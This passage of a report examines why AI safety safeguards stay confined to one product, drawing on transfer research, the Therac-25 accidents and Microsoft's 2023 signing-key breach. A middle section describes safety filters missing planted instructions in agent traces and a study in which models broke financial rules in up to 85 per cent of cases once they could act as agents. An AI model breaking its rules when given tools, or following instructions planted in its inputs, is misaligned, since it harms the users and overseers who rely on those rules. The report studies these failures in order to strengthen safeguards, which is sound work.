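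Szulanski's choice of companies may also have hidden the effect of motivation. He looked for firms that had strong incentives to transfer practices, were already trying to, and treated it as a priority. If every recipient in such firms had been equally keen, motivation couldn't have explained why some transfers went worse than others. His recipients did differ somewhat in motivation, but probably less than product teams do at a company that has never made transfer a priority.

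The barrier labels also cover more than their names suggest. The questions on absorptive capacity covered skills and technical competence, but also whether the recipient had clearly divided roles and responsibilities for the transfer, which is close to the ownership gap, supposed to be a rival explanation. Two of the three questions on the arduous relationship were about whether each side sought collaboration or preferred to avoid it, and avoidance could easily reflect weak motivation. Of the top three barriers, only causal ambiguity is almost purely about knowledge.

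Some of the questions that measured stickiness also resemble those that measured its causes. The stickiness measure included whether the recipient knew what to ask the source, and the absorptive capacity measure included whether it had the technical competence to absorb the practice. A respondent who thought the recipient lacked the necessary knowledge would probably have rated it poorly on both. Part of the high correlation may therefore come from measuring the same problem twice.

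Finally, Szulanski's survey was correlational, so it can't rule out that people went through a difficult transfer and decided afterwards that the recipient must have lacked the skills. Other researchers have since tested his ranking.

A case study suggests that the questionnaires may have missed the role of internal politics. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008) argued that research on the subject had neglected power. One of the organisations they followed was a British internet company of about 200 people, which they called WebCo. WebCo bought a company called Wizard, which was better at looking after existing customers. WebCo's training manager wanted to adopt Wizard's methods, while the sales manager defended the existing approach of finding new customers by cold calling. Both understood the new methods. The training manager won the support of senior management,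 WebCo moved some of Wizard's best performers into its own operation, and the sales manager left. Easterby-Smith and colleagues concluded that WebCo's ability to appreciate the new knowledge depended on its people's existing knowledge and interests, but that its ability to use it depended on internal politics.

Szulanski studied transfers already under way in firms that wanted to share practices, and found that knowledge problems were more strongly associated with difficulty than weak motivation was. For a safeguard, this is good evidence about implementation and ramp-up in companies outside the AI industry, but weak evidence about why a transfer never starts.

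### Causal ambiguity and the Therac-25

Causal ambiguity, the second barrier in the ranking, can cause even a capable and willing team to fail, because the source may not know which part of its practice produces the good results. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, is a well-documented example.

According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French partner before it made the Therac-25. Both earlier machines added software, only for convenience, to older designs that could run without a computer, and both kept the hardware interlocks that physically prevent a dangerous beam. AECL reused some of this software in the Therac-25, but it gave the new machine's software more responsibility for safety and chose to leave out some of the hardware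 protections.

The machine massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. One was a man in Tyler, Texas, whose doctors had prescribed 180 rads. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a correction finished within that time, leaving part of the machine set for X-rays and part for electrons. Based on later simulations, the man received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same error overdosed a second patient in Tyler, who also died.

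The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that the hospital's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and that the problem then stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, he worked out that the students were triggering the bug by making unusual mistakes and correcting them in unusual ways. On the Therac-20, the bug was only a nuisance because separate hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on when it occurred.

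Before Borger's discovery, anyone at AECL who looked at the Therac-20's record would have seen years of patient treatment without an overdose from this bug. The record was consistent with sound software, but also with hardware that was stopping the software's errors. AECL built the next machine as if the software were sound and left out much of the hardware that had been stopping those errors.

The company also lacked the knowledge it would have needed to find out. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL produced very little documentation while one person wrote the software over several years. Its quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20. AECL's 1983 safety analysis seems to have left out software errors because the company assumed that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would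 select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justification.

Ignorance may not have been the only cause. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming an accident on a single cause, and they note that companies were starting to see hardware backups as not worth the expense. A wish to save money could have led AECL to the same design. Leveson and Turner also couldn't get detailed information about AECL's software development, so they had to infer much about its methods from letters and other indirect sources.

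Two of their lessons apply directly to safeguards. The first is that safety, they write, is "a quality of the system in which the software is used", so good software can become dangerous when engineers move it to a different system. The second is that engineers should record the reasons for their design decisions so that nobody accidentally undoes those decisions later. If a note in AECL's files had explained which software errors the Therac-20's circuits protected against, removing the circuits might have looked much less reasonable, though AECL would first have had to know about those errors. In her retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

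### Handing a chat filter to a coding agent team

Suppose Larkfield's chat team gives the coding agent team its filter for harmful requests. The filter is a small model that scores each message from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be harmful. In the chat app, Larkfield blocks anything above 0.9 and sends anything from 0.6 to 0.9 to a human reviewer. The chat team took two years to arrive at these settings, and most of what it learned in that time isn't in the code.

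| Subject | What the chat team knows | What can break if the agent team gets only the code |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | It blocks at 0.9 because 0.8 also blocked nurses asking about overdoses | The agent team keeps 0.9 although the scores mean something else in its product, or changes it by guesswork |
| Thresholds | After a wrong block, a chat user rephrases the question | A wrong block stops the agent halfway through a change to forty files |
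| Test data | Its test messages all came from chat, and chat reviewers labelled them | The agent team reruns the chat tests, gets good results and learns nothing about its own product |
| Test data | It trained the filter on some of the messages and kept others for testing | The agent team tests the filter on examples it has already seen |
| Known failures | The filter reads only the first 2,000 words, which is enough for almost any chat message | A harmful instruction near the end of a long file gets through |
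| Known failures | It overreacts to violent words | It blocks "kill the child process", a routine instruction to stop a program |

Larkfield and its numbers are invented, and no AI company appears to have published an account of such a hand-over. But researchers have tested public filters in settings their developers didn't design them for, and the results suggest that the problems are real.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tested a small public filter, Qwen3Guard, on eight sets of ordinary prompts and replies. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a filter catches most of the harmful cases and most of its alarms are correct. Qwen3Guard scored between about 65 and 86. On records of agents at work, including their tool calls and results, it scored 9.8. A score that low means that it either missed more than 90 per cent of the harmful cases or was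 wrong in more than 90 per cent of its alarms. A larger version of Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored slightly lower.

The filter's confidence scores also became unreliable. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2 to 9 percentage points on prompts and replies, but 49 points on the agent records. If a Larkfield engineer copied the 0.9 threshold, a score above it would no longer be a reliable sign that the filter was right.

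A filter can also get much worse at catching violations with almost no increase in false alarms. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85 per cent of a curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9 per cent of harmless cases. On a test where attackers planted instructions for an agent to follow, it flagged only 54 per cent and wrongly blocked 10 per cent. A team that watched only for complaints about wrong blocks would hardly notice the difference.

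Even a filter that kept its accuracy might need a new threshold, because an agent takes so many steps in one task. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless steps. If the errors are independent, a chat with five messages has about a 5 per cent chance of a wrong block, and an agent task with forty steps has about a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). An error rate that the chat team may consider excellent therefore disrupts a third of the agent team's harmless tasks, and the agent team will be under pressure to switch the filter off.

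To choose a better threshold, the agent team needs test data from its own kind of work. For example, *AgentGuard* (2026), a paper on safeguards for coding agents, used 642 documented failures, each recorded with the user's instruction, every step the agent took, the output of its tools and the effects on the stored code. A chat message has nothing comparable to the last three. The researchers also split the data by task, so that no task used to write the safeguards appeared in the test. An engineer who had never evaluated a filter might split the records at random and overestimate how well the safeguards work.

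The chat team's list of known failures is probably incomplete in the same way as AECL's knowledge of the Therac-20. The filter protects chat users, but so do the model's own refusals and reviewers who know the latest slang. If few harmful answers get through, the chat team can't easily tell how much the filter contributed. It may hand the filter over in good faith, believing that the filter is what keeps chat safe.

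Those other protections may be weaker in the coding agent. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) tested two models in a simulated financial system with the same rules and requests, first as chatbots that could only write and then as agents that could carry out transactions. Both models followed the rules perfectly as chatbots but broke them in up to 85 per cent of cases as agents. Yu tested only two models in one artificial setting, but the result suggests that a model that refuses harmful requests in chat may not back up the filter equally well in an agent. Larkfield's agent does have human reviewers, but they may never have learned to judge whether code is harmful.

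The agent team can still make the filter useful by training it further. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and had a model rewrite them in several forms, including conversations and records of agents at work. After training on these, the small filter's score on the agent test rose from 9.8 to 66.4, while its scores on ordinary prompts and replies stayed within about one point of their earlier values. A score of 66 still leaves many errors, and the training examples were synthetic. But 1,000 cases is not a large number for an AI company. It is harder to know that the filter needs this training, and a team that received only the code would have no particular reason to suspect it.

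Better documents would help with some of this. Deng and colleagues note that missing records have hindered the transfer of knowledge between AI teams. The chat team could write down the 2,000-word limit and the reason for the 0.9 threshold in an hour. But it doesn't know how the filter behaves on code, and it would struggle to describe how its reviewers decide borderline cases. Cohen and Levinthal expected trouble when one unit simply hands a design to another. They pointed instead to Japanese companies that moved research staff into marketing and manufacturing, often for several years.

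Larkfield could try a smaller version and lend the agent team one of the chat team's engineers for three months. The loan would also test the explanation. If the filter works well by the end, the agent team probably lacked the knowledge. If the engineer spends the three months waiting for someone to schedule the work, Larkfield will have to look for another explanation.

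## Second explanation: the product team has too little reason to adopt

If the engineer whom Larkfield lent to the coding agent team does spend the three months waiting, the reason may be that the team understands the filter but doesn't want it. The team has a launch date and a list of features customers have asked for, and the filter would slow the product down. If a user comes to harm, the company's lawyers and press office will deal with most of the consequences. On this view, a safeguard doesn't spread beyond one product because the next team would bear its drawbacks while others got most of the benefit.

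### Why business units ignore their neighbours

The strategy scholar Michael Porter, whose view Szulanski's survey contradicted, argued in a 1985 book on competitive advantage that the units of a large company would rarely seek or share know-how unprompted, even when the company would gain. Managers answer for their own unit's results. Working with another unit takes time and means giving up some control, the benefits often fall unevenly, and pay systems seldom reward managers for helping other units. Porter therefore wanted top management to provide the incentive. He drew on the experience of diversified companies and did not measure how often transfers failed for this reason.

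Pride could keep a product team from adopting a safety practice, just as a badly designed bonus could. Engineers describe the "not invented here" syndrome as a long-established team's belief that nobody outside it could produce anything useful, though Cohen and Levinthal suspected that ignorance explains part of the syndrome. Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, looked for the syndrome in 50 project groups at one American company's research laboratory. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, the laboratory's professionals listed everyone they had talked to about work. Nine managers rated the projects they knew on a seven-point scale.

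Groups whose members averaged less than 1.5 years on the project scored 4.29 for performance. Scores were between 4.8 and 4.9 for groups averaging 1.5 to five years, and fell to 4.07 for groups averaging five years or more. Among the 30 groups that averaged at least 2.5 years, the longer-serving ones talked less to professionals outside the company (a correlation of −0.32). The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the drop in performance mainly to reduced communication within the groups and with important outside sources.

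This is weak evidence about transfer inside a company. Katz and Allen counted conversations but didn't ask anyone's opinion of outside ideas, so the older groups may simply have become more specialised. There was also no strong decline in contact with the laboratory's other departments or the company's other divisions, which is how one product team would hear about another's safeguard. Many AI products, such as OpenAI's Sora app, are also too new for anyone to have spent five years on them.

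*Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) described managers with nearly the opposite habit, who eagerly copied competitors and neglected their own colleagues. One of its two cases was Fresh Choice, an American chain of 51 salad-buffet restaurants. Its managers admired Zoopa, a rival with four restaurants, and borrowed its food, design and programme for hiring friendlier staff. In 1997 Fresh Choice bought Zoopa, partly for what its director of strategic planning called "intellectual capital". Fresh Choice's executives then lost interest in Zoopa's ideas and concentrated on cutting its costs. Within three months, all three Zoopa general managers who had joined after the purchase had left.

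By contrast, in the other case, researchers at Xerox developed a web service that printed, summarised and translated documents and charged per click. Xerox's management called the project an "ugly baby" and had cut off its funding by 1999. When a start-up called Impresse offered something similar, Xerox sent two managers to find out whether to partner with it or buy it.

Menon and Pfeffer give two reasons for this behaviour. Colleagues compete for promotions, so a manager who adopts a colleague's idea helps a rival, whereas copying a competing company looks like initiative. Colleagues' work is also easier to inspect, so its faults are easier to see. After the purchase, for instance, Fresh Choice's president could see how much food Zoopa wasted. The lower opinion of Zoopa may have been partly accurate, and the earlier admiration too generous.

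To measure the difference in credit, the researchers asked 110 business students to imagine running a hotel chain and to set bonuses of $0 to $100 for two managers with similar results. One manager had copied services from another hotel in the chain, the other from a chief competitor. The students gave the first an average of $42.31 and the second $57.10, about 35 per cent more. They also rated the second manager as more creative and competent. In a separate survey, 42 experienced managers rated learning from outsiders as slightly more important to their organisation's success than learning from colleagues (4.3 against 3.9 on a five-point scale).

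The students saw both managers side by side, which encouraged them to look for a difference, and the money they handed out was imaginary. Menon and Pfeffer called their work exploratory. But a follow-up by Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006), *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, supports the point about rivalry. It found that the more threatening people considered a rival inside the organisation, the more they avoided that rival's knowledge, whereas a greater threat from an outside rival made them keener to learn. A Chicago Booth Review article on this research, also titled *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, adds that company incentives give too little weight to employees' role as learners.

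Both theories predict that Larkfield's image team will be reluctant to adopt the chat team's filter, but they differ on what would happen if another company offered an equally good one. A team with the "not invented here" syndrome would reject that filter too, while a team whose manager is competing with the chat team's manager for promotion might buy it. Larkfield would then pay twice for the same protection, but its users would have it. So the bias that Menon and Pfeffer describe is less dangerous than the syndrome if an equivalent safeguard is for sale. There may be no equivalent for sale when a safeguard exists only inside the company, such as a filter that reads the model's internal activity.

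### A safeguard that pays for the company but not for the team

A team may refuse a good safeguard even without pride or rivalry. Suppose that Larkfield's image tool has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a scandal that would cost the company $500 million, an expected loss of $10 million a year. A filter would remove this risk but would cost the image team $2 million a year in engineering time and lost customers. The company would be $8 million a year better off with the filter.

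The image team would bear only part of the loss from a scandal. The company would pay for any lawsuits, and customers angry about a picture may cancel the chat app as well. The manager who declined the filter may also have changed jobs by then. Someone who runs the team for two years has about a 96 per cent chance of leaving before any scandal happens, but would pay for the filter in both years.

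A product team that would bear only a tenth of a $10 million loss will decline a $2 million safety practice that prevents it, because the practice would save the team only $1 million.

| Share of the loss that the team feels | Gain the team sees | Team's result after paying $2 million | Team's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 million | −$1.5 million | Declines |
| 10% | $1 million | −$1 million | Declines |
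| 20% | $2 million | 0 | Could go either way |
| 25% | $2.5 million | +$0.5 million | Adopts |
| 50% | $5 million | +$3 million | Adopts |

The team adopts the filter if its share of the $10 million exceeds the $2 million cost, which requires a share above 20 per cent. Below that, the team is right that adopting the filter isn't in its own interest, but the company is $8 million worse off for each year without it.

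Larkfield could change the decision by raising the team's share, for example by tying its manager's bonus to harm anywhere in the company. It could also pay part of the filter's cost from a central budget. At a share of 10 per cent, any contribution above $1 million would make the filter worthwhile for the team. Larkfield's total cost would stay the same, because the money only moves from one budget to another.

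The turning point also depends on when the team considers the filter. Adding it to a finished product might cost $6 million if the team has to rebuild part of the product and miss a launch. The company would still gain a net $4 million a year, but the team would agree only if it bore more than 60 per cent of the loss.

A team may also refuse because it underestimates the risk. If the image team thinks the risk is half its real size, it counts a saving of $5 million instead of $10 million, and its turning point rises from 20 to 40 per cent. A team that feels 30 per cent of the loss would then decline the filter, though it would have adopted it had it known the real risk. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the team underestimated the risk or felt too little of the loss. Larkfield could find out by explaining the risk first and offering money only if the team still declined.

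These numbers are invented, and real teams don't decide only by adding up money. Engineers may install a filter because they don't want their product to hurt anyone. Few companies could estimate the chance of a scandal to within a factor of two, let alone how much of the damage would fall on a given team. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that an expensive safeguard needs stronger incentives than a cheap one. Researchers can check this by asking people what they do at work.

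### What people who work on AI report

The broadest evidence comes from a 2026 review by Deng and colleagues of research on responsible AI, meaning work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI systems. They started with 45 studies they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people working in industry, which left 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025.

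More than 120 of them mention that companies often don't give this work priority over other AI development. Practitioners say they must fit evaluations into the product team's timetable, which leaves time for only superficial checks for bias. Leaders often resist proposals for this work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Companies assign engineers to the core model first, and responsible AI teams are often severely understaffed. Some practitioners say colleagues avoid the work and choose projects with more resources. More recent studies report more dedicated staff, but a large staffing gap remains.

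This large body of testimony fits the incentive explanation well. It also fits the first explanation, because Deng and colleagues also count more than 120 studies in which practitioners lack expertise. Of the 161 studies, at least 81 must report both problems. These counts don't show which problem matters more, especially since a company that gives the work low priority probably won't pay for training either.

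The methods of these studies can't settle the question either. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied mainly on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, another 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. In an experiment, researchers could give randomly chosen product teams the money to install a safeguard and compare them with teams that got none. Interviews record what people believe held them back, and it is easier to tell a researcher "we had no time" than "we didn't know how". Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues ask for future research on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

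Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied people in product management, who are closer to the decision because they set a team's priorities and prepare its product for launch. The researchers interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly in technology companies, and surveyed 303 people who worked in product management in several countries. About half of the survey respondents had the title of product manager, and only a fifth worked in information technology. All of them used generative AI at work or built it into products, so most were customers of AI companies rather than employees.

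One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, however, only 37 per cent named a lack of incentives as a challenge, while 77 per cent said it was unclear what responsible use looks like. People may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they need a reward to behave responsibly, but a difference of that size still favours the first explanation.

About 80 per cent of respondents had adopted at least one of eight practices. The most common were protecting private data (46.9 per cent) and training in responsible AI (42.6 per cent). About 30 per cent tested for bias, 25.4 per cent audited their AI tools and only 14.2 per cent did red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Smith and colleagues distinguish practices one person can do cheaply from those that need money, training or other people's help.

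They then compared these practices with conditions at work, allowing for industry and company size, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of doing something are the chance of doing it divided by the chance of not doing it. An odds ratio is the number by which a condition multiplies those odds.

| Condition at work | Odds ratios across the eight practices |
|---|---|
| Leaders committed to responsible AI | 1.94 to 4.42 |
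| Company principles on responsible AI | 1.83 (protecting data) to 7.06 (training) |
| Company policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) to 14.44 (red teaming) |
| Clear incentives | Statistically significant for six practices, but not for protecting data or for documenting data and models |

The largest figure, an odds ratio of 14.44, would overstate the difference if read as a ratio of percentages. If 5 per cent of people at companies without a policy did red teaming, it would imply about 43 per cent at companies with one, or nearly nine times the share. The comparison also can't establish that the policy came first, because companies that already do red teaming may be more likely to write a policy about it.

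The result for incentives is the most relevant here. The two practices with no reliable link to incentives both take little enough effort for one person to do alone, as we would expect from the Larkfield calculation. Moving a safeguard to another product usually takes several people and some delay, so it probably belongs with the more demanding practices. However, Smith and colleagues didn't ask about transfer between products, and all the answers are self-reported.

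*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives a closer view of launch pressure through interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, in technology companies, universities and government projects. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem requires expensive rework, as in the $6 million version of Larkfield's decision.

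One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the defending team should win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's group broke into weather prediction software and paused the sensors connected to it. Leaders at first liked the group's fake disaster reports and considered using them for publicity, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The second tester said the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

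Ren and colleagues discuss decoupling, the gap between policy and daily practice, as an idea from earlier research, not as one of their findings. The weather case still looks like an example of it, because the company could truthfully have said it had a red team, but its leaders stopped the test when the results became inconvenient. Two stories from 17 interviews can't show how common this is, and neither is about carrying a safeguard from one product to another.

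### When leaders correct the incentives

The strongest objection to this explanation is that a company's leaders should have noticed the problem. A public scandal or a lawsuit over the image tool hurts all of Larkfield, so its chief executive has reason to care about the whole $10 million loss. A chief executive who understood the calculation would pay for the filter or order the team to install it. If leaders generally did this, weak incentives inside product teams would explain few of the remaining gaps.

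Company leaders sometimes do give product teams a reason to adopt a safety practice. This fits Szulanski's low weights for motivation, which came from firms whose management had already made transfer a priority. Deng and colleagues found four arguments that practitioners use to win support from teams and leaders: the work could take less effort, it protects long-term profit and reputation, users want it, and regulation requires it or soon may. In two of the studies they reviewed, work on explaining an AI system's decisions gained support once customers had visibly asked for it. Leaders seem readiest to act when the benefit is concrete, for example when a customer might leave or a newspaper story has already appeared. Meta removed its rule on romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about it, and xAI first limited Grok's images after a public outcry.

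A missing safeguard that has not yet hurt anyone attracts no such attention. Customers who don't get an explanation can ask for one, but a parent has no way of noticing that an image tool lacks a filter. Larkfield's chief executive can't correct the image team's incentives without first learning that the chat team has a filter the image team lacks.

Leaders also have their own incentives. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that employees' targets are all about "growth, growth, growth and speed, speed, speed", and management sets those targets. In both of Menon and Pfeffer's cases, senior executives neglected knowledge their company already had, and at Fresh Choice they had even paid for it.

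When leaders do act, they may get only the appearance of a safeguard. Practitioners in many of the reviewed studies said appeals to profit tended to produce superficial compliance. A bonus for installing the filter could reward the image team even if it adopted the filter only on paper.

Even a well-informed chief executive has reason to correct the product team's incentives only up to the losses the company itself expects. Suppose the image tool does $10 million of harm a year to its users, but Larkfield expects lawsuits and lost sales to cost it only $1 million. A chief executive who took that whole $1 million into account would still refuse to spend $2 million on the filter. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company described similar reasoning to Ren and colleagues. The engineer said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety, and put its shareholders first because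 safety violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out.

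## Third explanation: nobody is responsible for carrying the safeguard across

On this view, a safeguard can stay in one product because of an ownership gap, meaning that nobody is responsible for carrying it to other products. This can happen even when teams are able and willing to use it. Larkfield's chat team would gladly share its self-harm filter, and the image team would gladly install it. But the chat team is responsible only for the chat app, and nobody on the image team knows the filter exists.

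### Three jobs, one of them empty

Moving a safeguard involves three jobs, and a company can fill two of them without noticing that the last is vacant.

| Job | Who holds it at Larkfield | What the job requires |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the safeguard in the source product | An engineer on the chat team | Keep the filter accurate in chat |
| Owning safety in the receiving product | The image team's safety lead | Deal with the image tool's known risks |
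| Owning the transfer | Nobody | Find out which products may need the filter, get a decision from each, and check later that it still works |

Larkfield's organisation chart looks complete because it shows one employee responsible for safety in the image tool and another who looks after the filter. Both could be doing their jobs well and the image tool could still produce a picture that encourages self-harm, because neither is responsible for bringing the filter to the image tool.

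A transfer owner's main task is to make sure that somebody decides whether each product should have a given safeguard. The owner doesn't have to install every safeguard everywhere. If the image team has a good reason to refuse the filter, the owner records the reason, and the coverage table lists the filter as "omitted" instead of "absent".

The number of possible transfers grows faster than the number of products. If each of Larkfield's four products has one safeguard that the others might use, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible transfers. With ten products there would be 90. Larkfield would probably have ten safety leads by then, one for each product, but hiring them would not get the 90 possible transfers considered. Most of the transfers may be pointless, but somebody has to look at each one to find out.

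Larkfield could test this explanation by appointing a transfer owner and changing nothing else. If the filter is running in the image tool two months later, the missing owner was probably the obstacle. If the image team keeps turning the new owner away, weak incentives are the more likely cause. The test isn't perfect, because the image team would also learn from the appointment that management cares.

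### Microsoft's signing key

The best-documented example is a breach of Microsoft's email service, so applying it to AI safeguards is an inference. Microsoft had a safeguard in one of two sign-in systems and intended to extend it to the other, but had not done so when attackers broke in. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry members that investigated major cyber incidents.

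When someone signs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the account, so the person doesn't have to enter a password at every click. The sign-in system signs each token with a secret signing key, and the mail system accepts the token if the signature is genuine. A thief with the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without knowing any passwords. Key rotation, in which the company regularly replaces the key and stops accepting the old one, limits the damage because a stolen key soon becomes useless.

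Microsoft designed its consumer sign-in system, MSA, more than 20 years ago and later built a separate one, now called Entra, for businesses and governments. Staff rotated MSA's keys by hand. Microsoft automated rotation in Entra and planned to bring the same technology to MSA, but hadn't done so by 2023. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. The responsible teams got no automatic alerts about the age of the active keys.

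One of the consumer keys dated from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but had unforeseen trouble strengthening the consumer key systems. In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, was using this key to forge tokens. Microsoft could not establish how the group got it. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) blamed a file saved after a system crash, but in a March 2024 correction the company acknowledged that it had never found such a file containing the key.

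A consumer key should have opened only consumer mail, but a separate flaw let it open enterprise mail too. Customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account, so in 2018 Microsoft began publishing in one place the information needed to check both kinds of key. An application now had to check that a signature was genuine and that the key was the right kind for the account. Microsoft explained this in its documentation, but the code library it gave developers checked only the signature. When the mail system's developers switched to this shared source in 2022, they assumed the library did both checks.

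With both the key and the flaw, the group could enter essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. It entered accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its staff had written for a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence.

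### What the Board blamed

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it or set up an alert for ageing keys. It called stopping manual rotation and failing to prioritise automation troubling examples of decisions that gave security too little weight. More broadly, it blamed Microsoft's "organizational controls and governance" and its security culture. It recommended that Microsoft consider putting security improvements ahead of new features, so the two wouldn't compete for resources, and that the chief executive hold senior officers accountable.

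Microsoft intended to extend automatic rotation but failed to do so. This could have happened because nobody was assigned the work or given a deadline, though the Board does not say so in these findings. It could also have happened because an engineer was assigned the work but more urgent projects kept taking priority. The second explanation is closer to what the Board describes and fits the incentive explanation better.

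Some facts suggest that a missing owner was not the whole problem. Microsoft had set a retirement date for the key and had decided to stop manual rotation, so there were people in charge of consumer keys. They had also run into a technical obstacle. The clearest sign of a missing owner is that, after manual rotation stopped, a key Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021 stayed in use for more than two years. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking each month whether the consumer system had its replacement yet.

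The flaw in the mail system fits the first explanation better. The mail developers were responsible for the missing check, according to Microsoft's documentation, but they didn't know it.

### How Microsoft repaired it

Once there was an emergency, Microsoft made part of the transfer within days. Between 24 June and 3 July 2023, it cancelled the stolen key, fixed the flaw and issued new consumer keys from the enterprise infrastructure, which it considered safer.

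Full automation took longer. Microsoft's *Secure Identities*, an undated white paper written after the attack, describes enterprise key management as fully automatic and says consumer keys will use the same system "in the near future". It also describes a plan to rotate every key at least once every four weeks, which would have made a key from 2016 useless long before 2023.

The white paper was part of the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), a security programme that Microsoft announced in November 2023. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) records that automatic rotation was complete for both consumer and enterprise keys in the company's public and US government clouds. The report came about 15 months after the attack was discovered.

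The consumer system was even ahead on a later improvement. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported in April that the company had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which protect data while it is in use, and was still moving the enterprise service. By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95 per cent of the enterprise signing machines, according to a company progress summary.

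Microsoft also changed who answers for security. It appointed deputy chief information security officers, each accountable for one engineering division or for one of certain functions that cut across divisions. In September 2024 there were 13 such areas, including consumer products, AI and identity. The deputies and their chief form a Cybersecurity Governance Council, which is responsible for the company's overall cyber risk. Microsoft also built inventories that record who owns each component, made security part of every employee's performance review and tied senior leaders' pay to it.

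A deputy for identity is a plausible transfer owner for key rotation, since both sign-in systems deal with identity. A safeguard that fits no deputy's function would fall to the council as a group, which is risky. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of how accountability for AI fails, warns that when several teams or levels share responsibility, it can become so diluted that no single person is answerable. Microsoft's chief information security officer is above the deputies, but that helps only if somebody reports the gap.

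Microsoft has kept this structure and extended it. All 14 deputies had listed and ranked their risks by April 2025, and the *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) added three more functions, including one for suppliers. The most recent statement, *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, describes accountability through the deputies and a central risk register. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) presents the governance model as a way to "reduce silos" and counts three of the initiative's objectives as having met their targets. Neither document gives a new figure for signing keys.

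These are Microsoft's own accounts, and they don't show that clearer responsibility made the difference. The company changed responsibilities, pay and priorities at about the same time, and devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme. With that many people, it might have finished the consumer system without appointing deputies.

### Where AI workers place responsibility

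No one appears to have done a comparable investigation of an AI safeguard that failed to reach a second product. The evidence from AI work is mostly interviews about where people think their responsibility ends.

Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and found that the engineers often did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as within their agency, capability or responsibility. This is because engineers build AI systems from modules, using parts that other people made and passing the result on to someone else. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the effect as people taking responsibility only for the components they directly control, which can leave harms elsewhere in the chain unattended.

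There can be good reason for this. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder points out that engineers may not know how others collected the data they rely on, or how people will use the system they hand over. Similarly, Larkfield's chat engineers know how their filter behaves in chat, but they might reasonably think it presumptuous to tell the image team what it needs.

Poor records make the problem worse. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how spreading development over several teams and organisations makes it hard to trace a fault or find the party with the power to fix it. Each participant can then plausibly blame another.

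Most of this research is about chains of separate organisations, where no one person has authority over everyone. Sibling products share a chief executive, so an ownership gap between them should be easier to close, and there is less excuse for leaving it open.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. Some of these staff described product teams that treated ethical concerns as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand them all the work, even when only the product team understood the model.

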